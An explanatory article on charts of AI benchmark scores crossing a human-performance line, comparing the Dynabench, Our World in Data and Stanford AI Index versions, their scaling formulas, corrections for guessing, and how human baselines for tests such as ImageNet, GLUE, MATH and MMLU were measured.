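# Charts of AI benchmarks crossing the human line, and how to read them

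## What the chart shows and which versions are in use

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, the language researcher Sebastian Ruder describes a benchmark as having one or more datasets, one or more metrics, and a way to aggregate the results. Researchers often treat a human-level score as a milestone for their field.

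Since 2021, one kind of line chart has shown these milestones to a wide public. It plots several benchmarks over time on a common scale, with a horizontal line for human performance. The benchmark lines start below the human line and rise, and most of them cross it. Two separate charts fit this description. They look alike at a glance, but a statement that is true of one can be false of the other. One comes from a 2021 research paper and still circulates in versions redrawn by TIME magazine and by Our World in Data, a website that publishes data on global problems. The other appears in Stanford University's yearly AI Index report, which uses its own selection of tests and a different scale.

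### The parts of the chart

The horizontal axis shows calendar years. Each line represents one benchmark, and each point on it is one system's result, so successive points often come from different systems.

Raw scores cannot share a vertical axis, since speech tests count wrong words and reading tests count right answers. The chart makers therefore convert every score into a position relative to people. The human baseline is the score that researchers attribute to people on a benchmark, whether measured or estimated. The chart places all these baselines on one horizontal line, called the human line. The 2021 chart and later versions based on it also put every benchmark's starting score, the best system result reported when the benchmark came out, at the bottom of the axis. Every benchmark's line therefore starts at the same value (−1 in the 2021 paper, −100 at Our World in Data), and the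 human line is at zero. This gap scale shows how much of the distance from starting score to human baseline systems have covered. The AI Index uses a ratio scale, which gives a system's score as a percentage of the human baseline, so its lines begin at different heights.

A crossing is the first time a system's score reaches or passes the human baseline. One example is the reading test SQuAD, whose metric, F1, measures the average overlap between a system's answer and the correct one. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 score on the first version of the test was 67.75 in August 2016, passed the human score of 91.22 in September 2018, and reached 95.38 in 2020.

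Because of those extra four points, crossing and saturation need separate words. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so near its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes them. The ceiling is the highest score possible in practice, given wrong or ambiguous answers in the benchmark's key. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses the word in roughly this sense. The makers of the 2021 chart used it more loosely. In a 2023 post for the company Contextual AI, they used "saturating" to mean that the best systems start to surpass human performance. By that definition, SQuAD had saturated in 2018, although its top scores kept improving measurably for two more years.

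### What the tests ask

The oldest tests on the chart measure perception. A system has to recognize handwritten digits in MNIST, transcribe recorded conversations in Switchboard, and assign images to predefined categories in ImageNet.

The language tests came later. SQuAD consists of questions about short articles, to be answered briefly. Its second version combines the original 100,000 questions with more than 50,000 whose answers are not in the article. GLUE is a set of nine English-language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or whether one sentence follows from another. SuperGLUE is a similar set of harder tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE. MMLU consists of questions from a broad range of academic and professional subjects.

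Later versions of the chart add four more benchmarks: grade-school math word problems (GSM8K), short programming exercises (HumanEval), choosing how a described scene continues (HellaSwag), and reasoning tasks on which earlier models had done worse than people (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH).

A line can start later than the year its test came out. *Dynatask* (2022), a follow-up paper from the team behind the chart, dates Switchboard to 1992. Our World in Data's copy of the series has no points before 1998, so the speech line leaves out at least the first six years of Switchboard's use.

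### The 2021 figure and its purpose

Researchers had drawn human performance as a fixed line before. *SuperGLUE* (2019), which introduced the test of that name, has a graph of GLUE results rescaled so that human performance equals 1.0. By early July 2019 the best system had scored 88.4 on GLUE, compared with an estimated 87.1 for people. Its average was above the human estimate, but it exceeded that estimate on only four of the nine tasks.

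The famous chart's message appeared in words before the chart was drawn. Meta AI's launch post *Introducing Dynabench* (September 2020) gave the time to reach or beat human performance as about 18 years for MNIST, six for ImageNet and one for GLUE. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, a team from Facebook AI Research and several universities and institutes, then published the chart as the first figure of their research paper *Dynabench* (2021), with the caption "Benchmark saturation over time for popular benchmarks".

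This first version was smaller than the one most people have seen. One of the paper's co-authors showed it that April in a lecture, *Towards more meaningful benchmarks for natural language understanding* (Potts, 2021). The legend on the slides lists six tests: MNIST, GLUE, ImageNet, the two versions of SQuAD, and Switchboard. The time axis is marked from 2000 to 2020. SuperGLUE is absent, although the paper mentions that models already scored above people on its leaderboard.

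The Dynabench paper opens with the figure as evidence that fixed tests quickly stop being useful, and proposes a platform on which people write examples meant to fool a model. The same page warns against an inference that many later readers would draw. It says one "might be forgiven" for thinking that the field had created models with human-like language capabilities, but that practitioners knew "we are actually far from this goal." It adds that systems could be superhuman "according to the narrow criteria used to define human performance" and still fail on simple examples and in real use.

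They put much of the blame on the tests. Datasets contain accidental patterns that make a task easier than it looks, and a system can learn them instead of the skill. Meta AI had given two examples in the launch post. In visual question answering, the answer to a "how many" question is often "2". On a well-known inference test, which asks whether a hypothesis follows from a given sentence, a model can do well by reading only the hypothesis.

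The chart was first used to criticize how AI is measured, though the public came to know it as evidence of machines overtaking people. Kiela and colleagues also credited benchmarks with helping the field make "great strides", and they called the GLUE and SuperGLUE results remarkable achievements. They thought the progress was real but poorly measured. In his talk *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela (2022) gave a conference audience a choice between "We are done" and "We have a measurement problem", and argued for the second.

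The warning's claim that systems were far from human-like language ability described the models of 2021, so it shouldn't be quoted as a finding about the models of 2026. The reasoning behind the warning still applies. If a test is a weak proxy for an ability, a score above the human line is weak evidence of that ability, whenever a system achieves it.

### Redrawings and updates of the 2021 figure

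Ruder kept the warning when he reprinted the figure in his 2021 post, and added that the abilities behind these benchmarks, such as general question answering, were "far from being solved". According to Contextual AI, the journal Science used the figure in a 2022 article.

Max Roser's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), published by Our World in Data in December, brought the chart to a general readership. Roser rescaled it to run from −100 to 0 and explained that a line above zero means the system "scored more points in the relevant test than the humans". He too cautioned that outside standardized tests the performance of these systems was mixed, and in some real-world cases still much worse than that of people.

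The original team replaced its figure in 2023. In *Plotting Progress in AI*, a post on Contextual AI's blog, Douwe Kiela, Tristan Thrush, Kawin Ethayarajh and Amanpreet Singh called the old plot "hopelessly outdated" and its datasets "almost prehistoric". They first plotted language-model benchmarks alone, then added the new lines to the old figure. The combined data cover twelve tests: the original six, plus SuperGLUE, MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard. Each test's starting score is the best baseline result in the paper that introduced it. The team found later results largely through Papers with Code, a public repository of benchmark scores.

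The update also mixed two ways of testing, which the lines don't show. Older systems typically trained on examples of the task before taking the test, but by 2023 researchers often gave a general language model only a few worked examples, or none. The team noted that this change made the newer curves slightly less steep. They judged HellaSwag "basically solved" and identified BIG-Bench Hard as the only test where systems still lagged well behind people.

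TIME published its redrawn version of the chart on August 2, 2023, in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*. Henshall (2023) argued there that growth in computing power and data, along with better algorithms, drives AI progress predictably. Henshall used the chart to support a forecast, a quite different purpose from that of Kiela's team, who had made it to criticize the tests.

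The version that readers can now find most easily online is Our World in Data's interactive chart, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024). It renames all twelve series from the 2023 update. MNIST becomes "Handwriting recognition", MMLU becomes "General knowledge tests" and SuperGLUE becomes "Nuanced language interpretation". The new labels help lay readers but also suggest a broader measurement than the old ones. For example, the line called "Complex reasoning" appears to measure complex reasoning in general, but it shows scores on BIG-Bench Hard. The accompanying text describes the scale and the tests but has no caution like the one Roser wrote in 2022.

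Our World in Data's credit line can also mislead. It gives the title of the 2021 paper, but the full citation leads to the 2023 blog post. The figure in the 2021 paper doesn't include MMLU or HumanEval, so citing that paper doesn't support a point about either benchmark.

The interactive chart also covers only 1998 to 2023. Its page was still live on December 3, 2026, and listed a last update of April 2, 2024 and a next update expected on January 3, 2027. The underlying record, Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), has a modification date of August 17, 2026, but its time span still ends in 2023. The complex-reasoning line, which was behind the others in the 2023 update, has had no new point since.

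### The AI Index chart

For Stanford's separate chart, the AI Index team chooses its own benchmarks and collects its own scores. Stanford HAI states in the 2026 edition that the team also developed its own scaling method. A value of 105% on this chart means that the year's best system scored 5% above the human baseline. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) also lists Papers with Code among its sources of scores, so the two charts' data are not wholly independent.

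The benchmarks on the chart change from year to year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* plots nine benchmarks from 2012 to 2023. Six of them also appear in both the 2025 and 2026 editions: ImageNet, SuperGLUE, SQuAD 2.0, MMLU, VQA (questions about images) and MATH (competition mathematics problems). The other three are the first version of SQuAD, aNLI (inference) and VCR (visual common sense).

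The 2025 edition dropped those three and added two harder tests: GPQA Diamond, which contains PhD-level science questions, and MMMU, which combines text and images at expert level. The legend now shows eight lines. The accompanying text is inconsistent, referring to eight benchmarks "corresponding to 11 tasks" and then to one benchmark for each task. One of the dropped tests measured visual common sense, which the team had named in 2024 as an area where systems still trailed people, so the 2025 chart no longer tracks that area.

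The 2026 edition has eleven lines and runs to 2025. It adds AIME, a mathematics competition; SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software; and OSWorld, which tests whether it can use ordinary computer programs. Of the eleven benchmarks, only ImageNet, SuperGLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and MMLU also appear on Our World in Data's chart.

MUFG's *AI Performance vs. Humans* (2025), a "Chart of the Day" from the Japanese banking group, reproduced the 2025 AI Index chart that December and cut the time axis to start in 2015. It prints 8% beside competition mathematics and 82% beside reading comprehension, the levels where those lines start on the chart. On the gap scale, both would have started the same distance below the human line.

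Even editions of the same report can give different dates for a crossing. The 2021 edition dates the crossing on the first version of SQuAD to September 2018. The 2024 edition, which uses the same test to represent basic reading comprehension, dates it to 2017. Neither edition explains the difference, but a change of metric or human baseline would be enough to produce it.

### The versions side by side

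| Version | Benchmarks | Years covered | Scale | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiela and colleagues, 2021 | 6: MNIST, Switchboard, ImageNet, SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0, GLUE | Axis marked 2000–2020 | Gap, −1 to 0 | The authors' own compilation |
| Contextual AI, 2023 | 12: the six above, SuperGLUE, MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, HellaSwag, BBH | 1998–2023 | Gap, −1 to 0 | Benchmark papers; Papers with Code |
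| Henshall in TIME, 2023 | Drawn from the 2023 update | To 2023 | Gap | Contextual AI |
| Our World in Data, 2024 | The same 12, under the names of capabilities | 1998–2023 | Gap, −100 to 0 | Contextual AI |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | 9: ImageNet, VQA, VCR, SuperGLUE, aNLI, SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0, MATH, MMLU | 2012–2023 | Ratio, human = 100% | AI Index team |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | 8: drops VCR, aNLI and SQuAD 1.1; adds GPQA Diamond and MMMU | 2012–2024 | Ratio, human = 100% | AI Index team |
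| Stanford HAI, 2026 | 11: adds AIME, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld | 2012–2025 | Ratio, human = 100% | AI Index team |

A chart's publication date is a poor guide to the age of its data. MUFG's December 2025 reprint uses scores that the AI Index team collected in early January of that year. At the end of 2026, the newest points on Our World in Data's chart are about three years old, and those on the latest AI Index chart are about one year old.

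AI benchmark scores can change a lot in three years. On SWE-bench, systems solved 4.4% of the problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024, according to the 2025 edition of the Stanford HAI report. On OSWorld, accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human accuracy, according to the 2026 edition. Our World in Data's chart includes neither test, so its flat right-hand edge marks the end of data collection and doesn't show whether progress stopped.

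A reader can usually identify the chart without a caption. Negative numbers on the vertical axis point to the 2021 figure or a chart based on it, and capability names with −100 at the bottom of the axis point to Our World in Data. An axis from 0% to 120% points to the AI Index, whose editions differ in the tests they include. The 2026 legend lists SWE-bench Verified, the 2025 legend lists GPQA Diamond but not SWE-bench Verified, and the 2024 legend lists neither.

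## How scores are put on one scale

Calculating a point on the gap scale requires the system's score, the human baseline and the starting score. The ratio scale requires only the first two. Anyone who has these numbers can recompute the points by hand and see how much of a line's shape comes from the scale and how much from the systems.

### The two formulas

Contextual AI's 2023 post gives the gap scale as

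(X − Human) / |Start − Human|

where X is the score to plot, Human is the human baseline and Start is the starting score. The vertical bars stand for absolute value, so the bottom of the fraction is a plain distance: the number of raw points between the first systems and people. The top of the fraction is the distance a system still has to cover, with a minus sign as long as it is behind. At the starting score the two distances are equal and the result is −1. At the human baseline the result is 0.

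Kiela and colleagues left the numbers in that form, and Our World in Data multiplies them by 100. Adding 1 before multiplying would give an axis from 0% to 100% that shows the share of the gap systems have covered. Only the labels differ between these three versions, so the lines keep the same shape, and −0.25, −25 and "75% of the gap" all describe the same result. Covering 75% of the gap is not the same as reaching 75% of the human score.

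Researchers who train systems to play Atari video games were putting scores on one scale before this chart was made, because each game awards points in its own way. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022), a paper on such systems, traces normalized game scores to work published in 2013 and 2015, and gives the general form as (score − base) / (reference − base). With the starting score as the base and the human baseline as the reference, this is the gap scale plus 1. Any chart of this kind therefore depends on which results are chosen as the base and the reference.

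The AI Index formula is shorter:

X / Human

The bottom of this axis is a raw score of zero, which may be far below anything a system ever scored on the test.

### One benchmark on both scales

MATH is a set of 12,500 competition problems that researchers at UC Berkeley introduced in 2021. According to the 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's report, AI systems solved 6.9% of the problems in 2021, the best system solved 84.3% in 2023, and the human baseline is 90%. The gap charts don't include MATH, but their formula works on it just as it does on any other test.

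On the gap scale, the distance from the starting score to the human score is 90 − 6.9, or 83.1 points. The 2021 result is (6.9 − 90) / 83.1 = −1, and the 2023 result is (84.3 − 90) / 83.1, or about −0.07. On the ratio scale, the 2021 result is 6.9 / 90, or about 8%, and the 2023 result is 84.3 / 90, or about 94%. Both charts would show scores climbing from near the bottom to just under the human line. The charts look similar because MATH scores started close to zero, so the distance from the start is nearly the same as the distance from zero.

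SuperGLUE started much higher. The best baseline in the *SuperGLUE* paper was a version of the language model BERT with extra training on related tasks. It averaged 71.5, against an estimated 89.8 for people. On the gap scale this result is −1, like every other starting score. On the ratio scale it is 71.5 / 89.8, or about 80%. One chart puts the system at the very bottom and the other puts it four fifths of the way to the human line. (A line on the AI Index chart can begin higher still, because the team plots only the year's best system, and a better one may arrive in the months after a benchmark comes out.)

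The two scales still differ as systems improve. The best MATH system of 2023 scored 5.7 points below people. A SuperGLUE system with the same shortfall would score 84.1. The ratio scale puts both at about 94%. The gap scale puts the MATH system at −0.07 and the SuperGLUE system at −0.31, which looks much farther from human level. SuperGLUE had only 18.3 points between its starting score and the human score, so each raw point moves its line about four and a half times as far as a point on MATH does.

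Both scales are valid. The gap scale measures how much of the initial gap between AI systems and people has closed since a benchmark's launch. This is a reasonable choice for Kiela's team, who wanted to show how quickly tests stop being useful. The ratio scale compares a score directly with the human score, regardless of how the first systems did.

Each scale also has a weakness at the bottom of the axis. The gap scale depends on how much effort a benchmark's creators put into their first systems. *SuperGLUE* also reports a score of 47.1 for always giving the most common answer. If that had been the best early result, it would be the starting score, and the system at 84.1 would plot at −0.13 instead of −0.31 with no change to the system itself. The ratio scale avoids this problem, but it compresses a benchmark that starts high into a narrow strip under the human line, where real improvement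 is hard to see.

Both formulas can also be reversed to recover raw scores, which helps in checking claims read off a chart. On the gap scale, the raw score is the human baseline plus the plotted value times the distance from start to human. A point at −0.5 would mean about 48% of problems solved on MATH, but an average of about 81 on SuperGLUE. On the ratio scale, the raw score is the plotted percentage of the human baseline. A point at 100% on MATH would mean 90% of the problems solved, not all of them. Readers of the SWE-bench Verified line have missed this distinction.

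### How far above the human line a score can go

A perfect score (X = 100) gives the highest possible point on either scale. That point is (100 − Human) / |Start − Human| on the gap scale and 100 / Human on the ratio scale.

The quantity 100 − Human is the percentage of test questions that people got wrong. A system can score above the human line only by getting some of those questions right, so the space above the line depends on how many mistakes the human test-takers made. On the gap scale, it also depends on the starting score.

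| Test | Start | Human | Perfect score, gap scale | Perfect score, ratio scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9 | 90 | 0.12 | 111% |
| SuperGLUE, average of all tasks | 71.5 | 89.8 | 0.56 | 111% |
| WiC, one of the SuperGLUE tasks | 69.5 | 80.0 | 1.90 | 125% |

The WiC task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. People did fairly badly on it and the first systems were not far behind, so a perfect score would be almost twice as far above the human line as the starting score was below it. On two other SuperGLUE tasks, COPA and WSC, *SuperGLUE* records a human score of 100, so a system that made no mistakes could only reach the human line.

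For this reason a reader can't compare heights above the line across benchmarks. The 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's report gives a top score of 93.0% on the science test GPQA Diamond, against 81.2% for expert human validators, or about 115% of the human baseline. A perfect score on MATH would plot at only 111%, below that science score, even though the science system still gets 7% of its questions wrong. A perfect score on GPQA Diamond would plot at 123%, beyond the 120% mark at the top of the printed axis.

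The real limits may be lower than the formulas suggest, because a benchmark's ceiling may be below 100. If 3% of the answers in SuperGLUE's key were wrong, for example, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 97, and its highest point on the gap scale would be 0.39 instead of 0.56. A line that levels off a little above the human line may have reached the benchmark's ceiling.

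### Tests that count errors

On speech tests, which count wrong words, a lower number is better. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports how professional transcribers did on a standard test set. Their error rate was 5.9% on the Switchboard recordings, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and 11.3% on the CallHome recordings, in which friends and relatives talk freely. The researchers' system, built at Microsoft, had error rates of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome.

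Raw error rates reverse the sign of the gap formula. The first system makes more errors than people, so X − Human is positive and the line starts at +1. The line falls toward zero as systems improve and drops below zero when a system beats people. On the published charts, Switchboard starts at the bottom like the other benchmarks, so the chart makers must have reversed the sign, although the formula in the Contextual AI post doesn't include that step.

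The absolute value causes the problem. Removing the bars and reversing the order of the terms gives (X − Human) / (Human − Start), which equals −1 at the start for both kinds of test. If the first system on Switchboard had an error rate of 25.9%, the Microsoft system would be at (5.8 − 5.9) / (5.9 − 25.9), or +0.005. That is correctly above the human line, but by too little to see on a chart. Converting the error rates to accuracy first, by subtracting them from 100, gives the same answer.

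The ratio scale has no equally simple fix for error rates. Dividing the system's error rate of 5.8% by the human rate of 5.9% gives 98%, which makes the system look worse than people. Converting both to accuracy first gives 94.2 / 94.1, or 100.1%. Dividing the human error rate by the system's gives 101.7%. The last two methods both put the system ahead, but their results diverge as the system's error rate falls. A system with half the human error rate would plot at 103% by the accuracy method and at 200% by the error method. Anyone who puts an error-rate test on a ratio scale has to state which conversion they used, because the reader can't work it out from the line.

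### Accuracy and mistakes

On both scales, every percentage point of accuracy counts the same. A rise from 50% to 51% moves a line as far as a rise from 98% to 99%, though the first removes one in fifty mistakes and the second removes half of them.

A value of 105% on the AI Index chart is a statement about scores. In terms of mistakes, it covers very different cases:

| Human score | System at 105% | Human mistakes per 100 | System mistakes per 100 | Reduction in mistakes |
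|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 63 | 40 | 37 | 7.5% |
| 90 | 94.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 45% |
| 95 | 99.75 | 5 | 0.25 | 95% |

On GPQA Diamond, the experts got 18.8% of the questions wrong and the best model got 7% wrong. A chart of accuracy shows the model about 15% above people, while a chart of mistakes would show it making fewer than half as many. The choice of measure also matters below the human line. In 2023 the best MATH system had covered 93% of the gap but still got 15.7% of the problems wrong. People got 10% wrong, so the system had to eliminate more than a third of its remaining mistakes to cover the last 7% of the gap.

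One remedy is to plot error on a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the error rate moves the line by the same distance. If error keeps halving at a steady rate, the line is straight, whereas on an accuracy scale it would flatten near the top. In *more on progress in image recognition*, srconstantin (2017) plotted six image benchmarks this way. All trended upward, with the possible exception of MNIST. Some of the lines were clearly straight, and the ImageNet results also looked straight when replotted from accuracy to the logarithm of error.

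A logarithmic scale suits tasks in which somebody has to find and fix each mistake, because halving the mistakes halves that person's work. But when few errors remain, it makes a difference of one or two answers look large. An error rate of 0.25% on a thousand-question test means only two or three wrong answers, so a couple of mistakes in the answer key could double the apparent error rate or reduce it to zero. An accuracy scale makes this noise look small, though it does the same to large improvements near the ceiling.

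### The score that guessing earns

A system that knows nothing about a subject can guess about a quarter of the answers correctly on a four-option multiple-choice test. Both scales count those correct guesses as performance.

The effect can be large. Always giving the most common answer earns 47.1 on SuperGLUE, which the ratio scale would show as 52% of human performance. On the gap scale the same strategy falls at −2.33, far below the bottom of the chart, so a reader never sees how much of the starting score was already above guessing. The scale that removes guessing puts the guessing score at 0 and the human baseline at 1:

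(X − Guessing) / (Human − Guessing)

By this measure, the best of the first systems on SuperGLUE was (71.5 − 47.1) / (89.8 − 47.1), or 57%, of the way from the guessing score to the human score. On the ratio scale, it scored 80%.

WSC, one of the individual tasks, is a more extreme case. It requires a system to decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun. The best-trained BERT system scored 64.3, while always giving the most common answer scored 65.1. A ratio chart would show that system at 64% of human performance, even though its score gave no evidence that it could do the task.

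*SuperGLUE* also includes a diagnostic test for gender bias, scored partly by parity, which is the share of paired sentences for which a system gives the same answer when only the pronoun's gender changes. A system that gives one answer to everything scores a perfect 100, while people scored 99.3, so it would cross the human line on a chart of parity alone. *SuperGLUE* warns that a high parity score means nothing unless accuracy is also high.

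Some metrics already correct for guessing. For another diagnostic test, *SuperGLUE* uses Matthews correlation, which measures agreement between a system's answers and the key. A system that always gives the most common answer scores 0. The choice of metric affects human scores as well as machine scores. People scored 77 on this measure, although their accuracy on the same test was 88%.

Game-playing research routinely corrects scores for guessing. *Hadamard Representation* (2024), a paper on training methods for game-playing systems, scores 51 Atari games by the formula above, with random play at 0 and the human score at 1, and reports the median across games. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), which describes tests for AI systems that do research, sets 0 at what a random guess or a default recipe would achieve and 1 at the best result known to be attainable. Because the top of this scale is fixed,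 a perfect score has the same height on every test. The scale has no human line, so it can't show a crossing.

A chart maker can correct for guessing only if someone has published the score that random guessing would get. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of criteria for judging benchmarks, gives a benchmark the full 15 points on this item if its developers state that score for every task, and none if they omit it without explaining why it doesn't apply. The stated reason is that users need the score to distinguish a model's ability from chance and from the effects of the chosen metric.

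*Scaling Language Models* (2021), a paper about the Gopher model, compared accuracy on 62 multiple-choice tasks before and after subtracting the guessing score question by question. The broad pattern of results stayed the same, though the corrected scores tracked model size more closely. This suggests that uncorrected charts are a fair guide to whether systems have improved, but a worse guide to how close they are to people.

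Correcting for guessing doesn't move the human line or the date of any crossing, because a system that scores the same as people still does so after the correction. It does move all other scores further from the line. GPQA Diamond offers four options per question, so guessing earns 25%, which is 31% of expert performance on the ratio scale. With guessing removed, that 31% becomes 0, and the top score of 93.0% moves from 115% to 121%.

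## Where the human line comes from

The human baselines for SuperGLUE and MMLU are both 89.8. The SuperGLUE figure comes mostly from crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, after a short training exercise. The MMLU figure is an estimate of how well strong exam candidates would do in their own subjects, and nobody took the whole test to produce it. Chart makers put both numbers on one human line, so the meaning of a crossing depends on whose performance the baseline represents and how researchers measured or estimated it.

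### Images and speech

The standard human error rate on ImageNet, 5.1%, is essentially one person's score. Each picture gets five guesses from 1,000 categories and counts as an error if none is correct. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the first annotator practiced on 500 images, then labeled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. A second annotator, who practiced on only 100 images, labeled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

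*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports that the first annotator's labeling interface showed 13 example pictures beside the name of each category. The two main kinds of human error were confusing similar categories, such as the 120 kinds of dog, and not realizing that a category existed. Part of the 5.1% error rate therefore reflects how well a person can learn a list of 1,000 names rather than eyesight.

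For Switchboard, two companies measured professional transcribers and got different results. Xiong and colleagues added the test recordings, without comment, to the batch that a commercial vendor was transcribing for Microsoft that week. One person transcribed each recording, and a second listened and corrected the transcript. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9%. Until then, researchers had often cited 4%, whose only stated source was a "personal communication".

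Five months later, Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM (2017) checked the new figure in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. They used three transcribers with a good record on past projects and a senior colleague who reviewed their work. The three had error rates of 5.3% to 6.1% before the review and 5.1% to 5.6% after it. IBM took the best result, 5.1%, as its estimate of human performance. By that standard, neither Microsoft's system, at 5.8%, nor IBM's own, at 5.5%, had reached human level.

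The two teams' results differed far more on CallHome, the recordings of friends and relatives, where IBM's best transcriber had an error rate of 6.8% and Microsoft's vendor 11.3%. Much of the difference seems to come from how carefully the transcribers worked. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work on another set of recordings, where transcribers had error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% when they were extremely careful and 9.6% when they worked quickly.

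### Crowdworkers and language tests

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured GLUE's human baseline of 87.1. They gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and excluded only those who got fewer than 65% of the examples right. Five workers then answered each test question, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. Nangia and Bowman called the result a conservative estimate of human performance. On the grammar task their workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study.

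The systems also saw far more examples than the human workers did. In one GLUE task, people judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The workers scored more than 12 F1 points below the language model BERT, which had trained on 364,000 labeled examples of the task. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the answer key. When they trained BERT on no more than 500 examples per task, its GLUE average fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

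Such details can decide a narrow crossing. The best system in early July 2019 scored 88.4, which was 1.3 points above the human average across nine equally weighted tasks. Using the linguists' grammar score would raise the human average by about 0.5 points. If the workers had also done as well on the Quora questions as BigBird, the leading system when Nangia and Bowman wrote, the human average would have been about 88.8, and the July system would not have crossed it.

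SuperGLUE's human scores come from several procedures. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) traces them for ten tasks, including the two diagnostic tests. For six of the tasks, the SuperGLUE team kept only workers who scored at or above the median in training, and took the majority answer of five workers on 100 questions per task. The other four scores come from earlier papers. Workers on one of those four, the reading task ReCoRD, earned $3.60 an hour, compared with $23.75 for the SuperGLUE team's six tasks.

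The human score of 80% on the word-meaning task WiC is an average of individual scores, whereas most of the other tasks use a panel's majority vote. A majority vote is usually more accurate than an individual. If five people each answer 80% of two-choice questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority answer is correct about 94% of the time. In practice people tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is smaller. A system that matches the human score on WiC has matched a typical annotator.

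On the first version of SQuAD, the human score measures agreement between workers. The researchers collected at least three answers to each question, treated one as the human answer and compared it with the others. A worker lost points for marking a correct phrase that was longer than the others'. Tedeschi and colleagues think this method probably underestimates people. The workers were also in a hurry, since the researchers advised them to answer five questions in two minutes. For the second version, the researchers took the majority of about five answers per question and suggested spending a minute on each question.

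### Students and experts

The 90% human baseline for MATH means 18 correct answers out of 20. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave six university students one hour to solve 20 problems, with all calculations done by hand. A student who doesn't like mathematics solved 8, and the others solved 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two top scorers had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and missed two problems because of small arithmetic errors.

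The six students averaged 72%, but the AI Index sets its human line at the top score. The best system of 2023, at 84.3%, is therefore below the line on its chart even though it outscored four of the six students. The sample is also very small, so a score of 18 out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99% for that person's true success rate. Hendrycks and colleagues called the comparison "rough but informative" and noted that experts could in theory solve every problem, given enough time.

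*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of college-level questions with images. Its human scores come from 90 college seniors, three for each of 30 subjects. Each student answered 30 questions in one subject and could consult textbooks. The paper gives a worst score of 76.2%, a medium score of 82.6% and a best score of 88.6%, and the AI Index uses the best.

A score for all 900 questions has to combine students from 30 subjects, so no single student can have earned that 88.6%. If "best" means the top scorer in each group of three, luck also raises the figure. Three equally able students, each expected to get 82.6% right, would differ by chance on a 30-question test. On average, the highest of the three would score up to about 6 points above 82.6%, which is the whole gap between the medium and best scores.

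MMLU has two human baselines. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) report that crowdworkers without special training got 34.5% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Their expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate of how a hypothetical team of top candidates in the 57 subjects would score. Where a task used questions from a real exam, they used the accuracy of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which is around 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where they had no such data, they made "an educated guess".

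The GPQA Diamond baseline results from how the questions were selected. The full GPQA set contains difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field got 65% of these right, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with free use of the web. The Diamond subset keeps 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts did not.

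Taken literally, that rule would give the validators a score of 100%. Stanford HAI puts it at 81.2%, so the subset must include some questions that an expert got wrong. Choosing questions because experts had answered them correctly still raises the experts' score. Experts who played no part in the selection should do worse, and they did. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that the PhD-level experts it had recruited scored 69.7% on the same subset.

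### The baselines side by side

| Benchmark | People | Training, pay, time and tools | Human score | Method described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | One annotator | 500 practice images; example pictures for every category | 5.1% error | *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* |
| Switchboard (Microsoft) | Professional transcribers, each with a second listener | Routine commercial work | 5.9% error | Xiong and colleagues |
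| Switchboard (IBM) | Best of three selected transcribers, with a senior checker | First pass took 12–14 times the length of the recording | 5.1% error | Saon and colleagues |
| SQuAD, first version | Crowdworkers; one answer compared with the rest | $9 an hour; five questions in two minutes | 91.2 F1 | Tedeschi and colleagues |
| GLUE | Crowdworkers; majority of five | 20 practice examples per task; about $17 an hour | 87.1 | Nangia and Bowman |
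| SuperGLUE | Mostly crowdworkers; usually a majority vote | 30 practice examples for six tasks; $3.60 to $23.75 an hour where known | 89.8 | Tedeschi and colleagues |
| MATH | Six university students; the AI Index uses the top score | One hour for 20 problems, by hand | 90% | Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) |
| MMLU, crowdworkers | People without special training | Not stated | 34.5% | Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) |
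| MMLU, experts | Nobody; an estimate from exam results | Those of the original exams | 89.8% | Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) |
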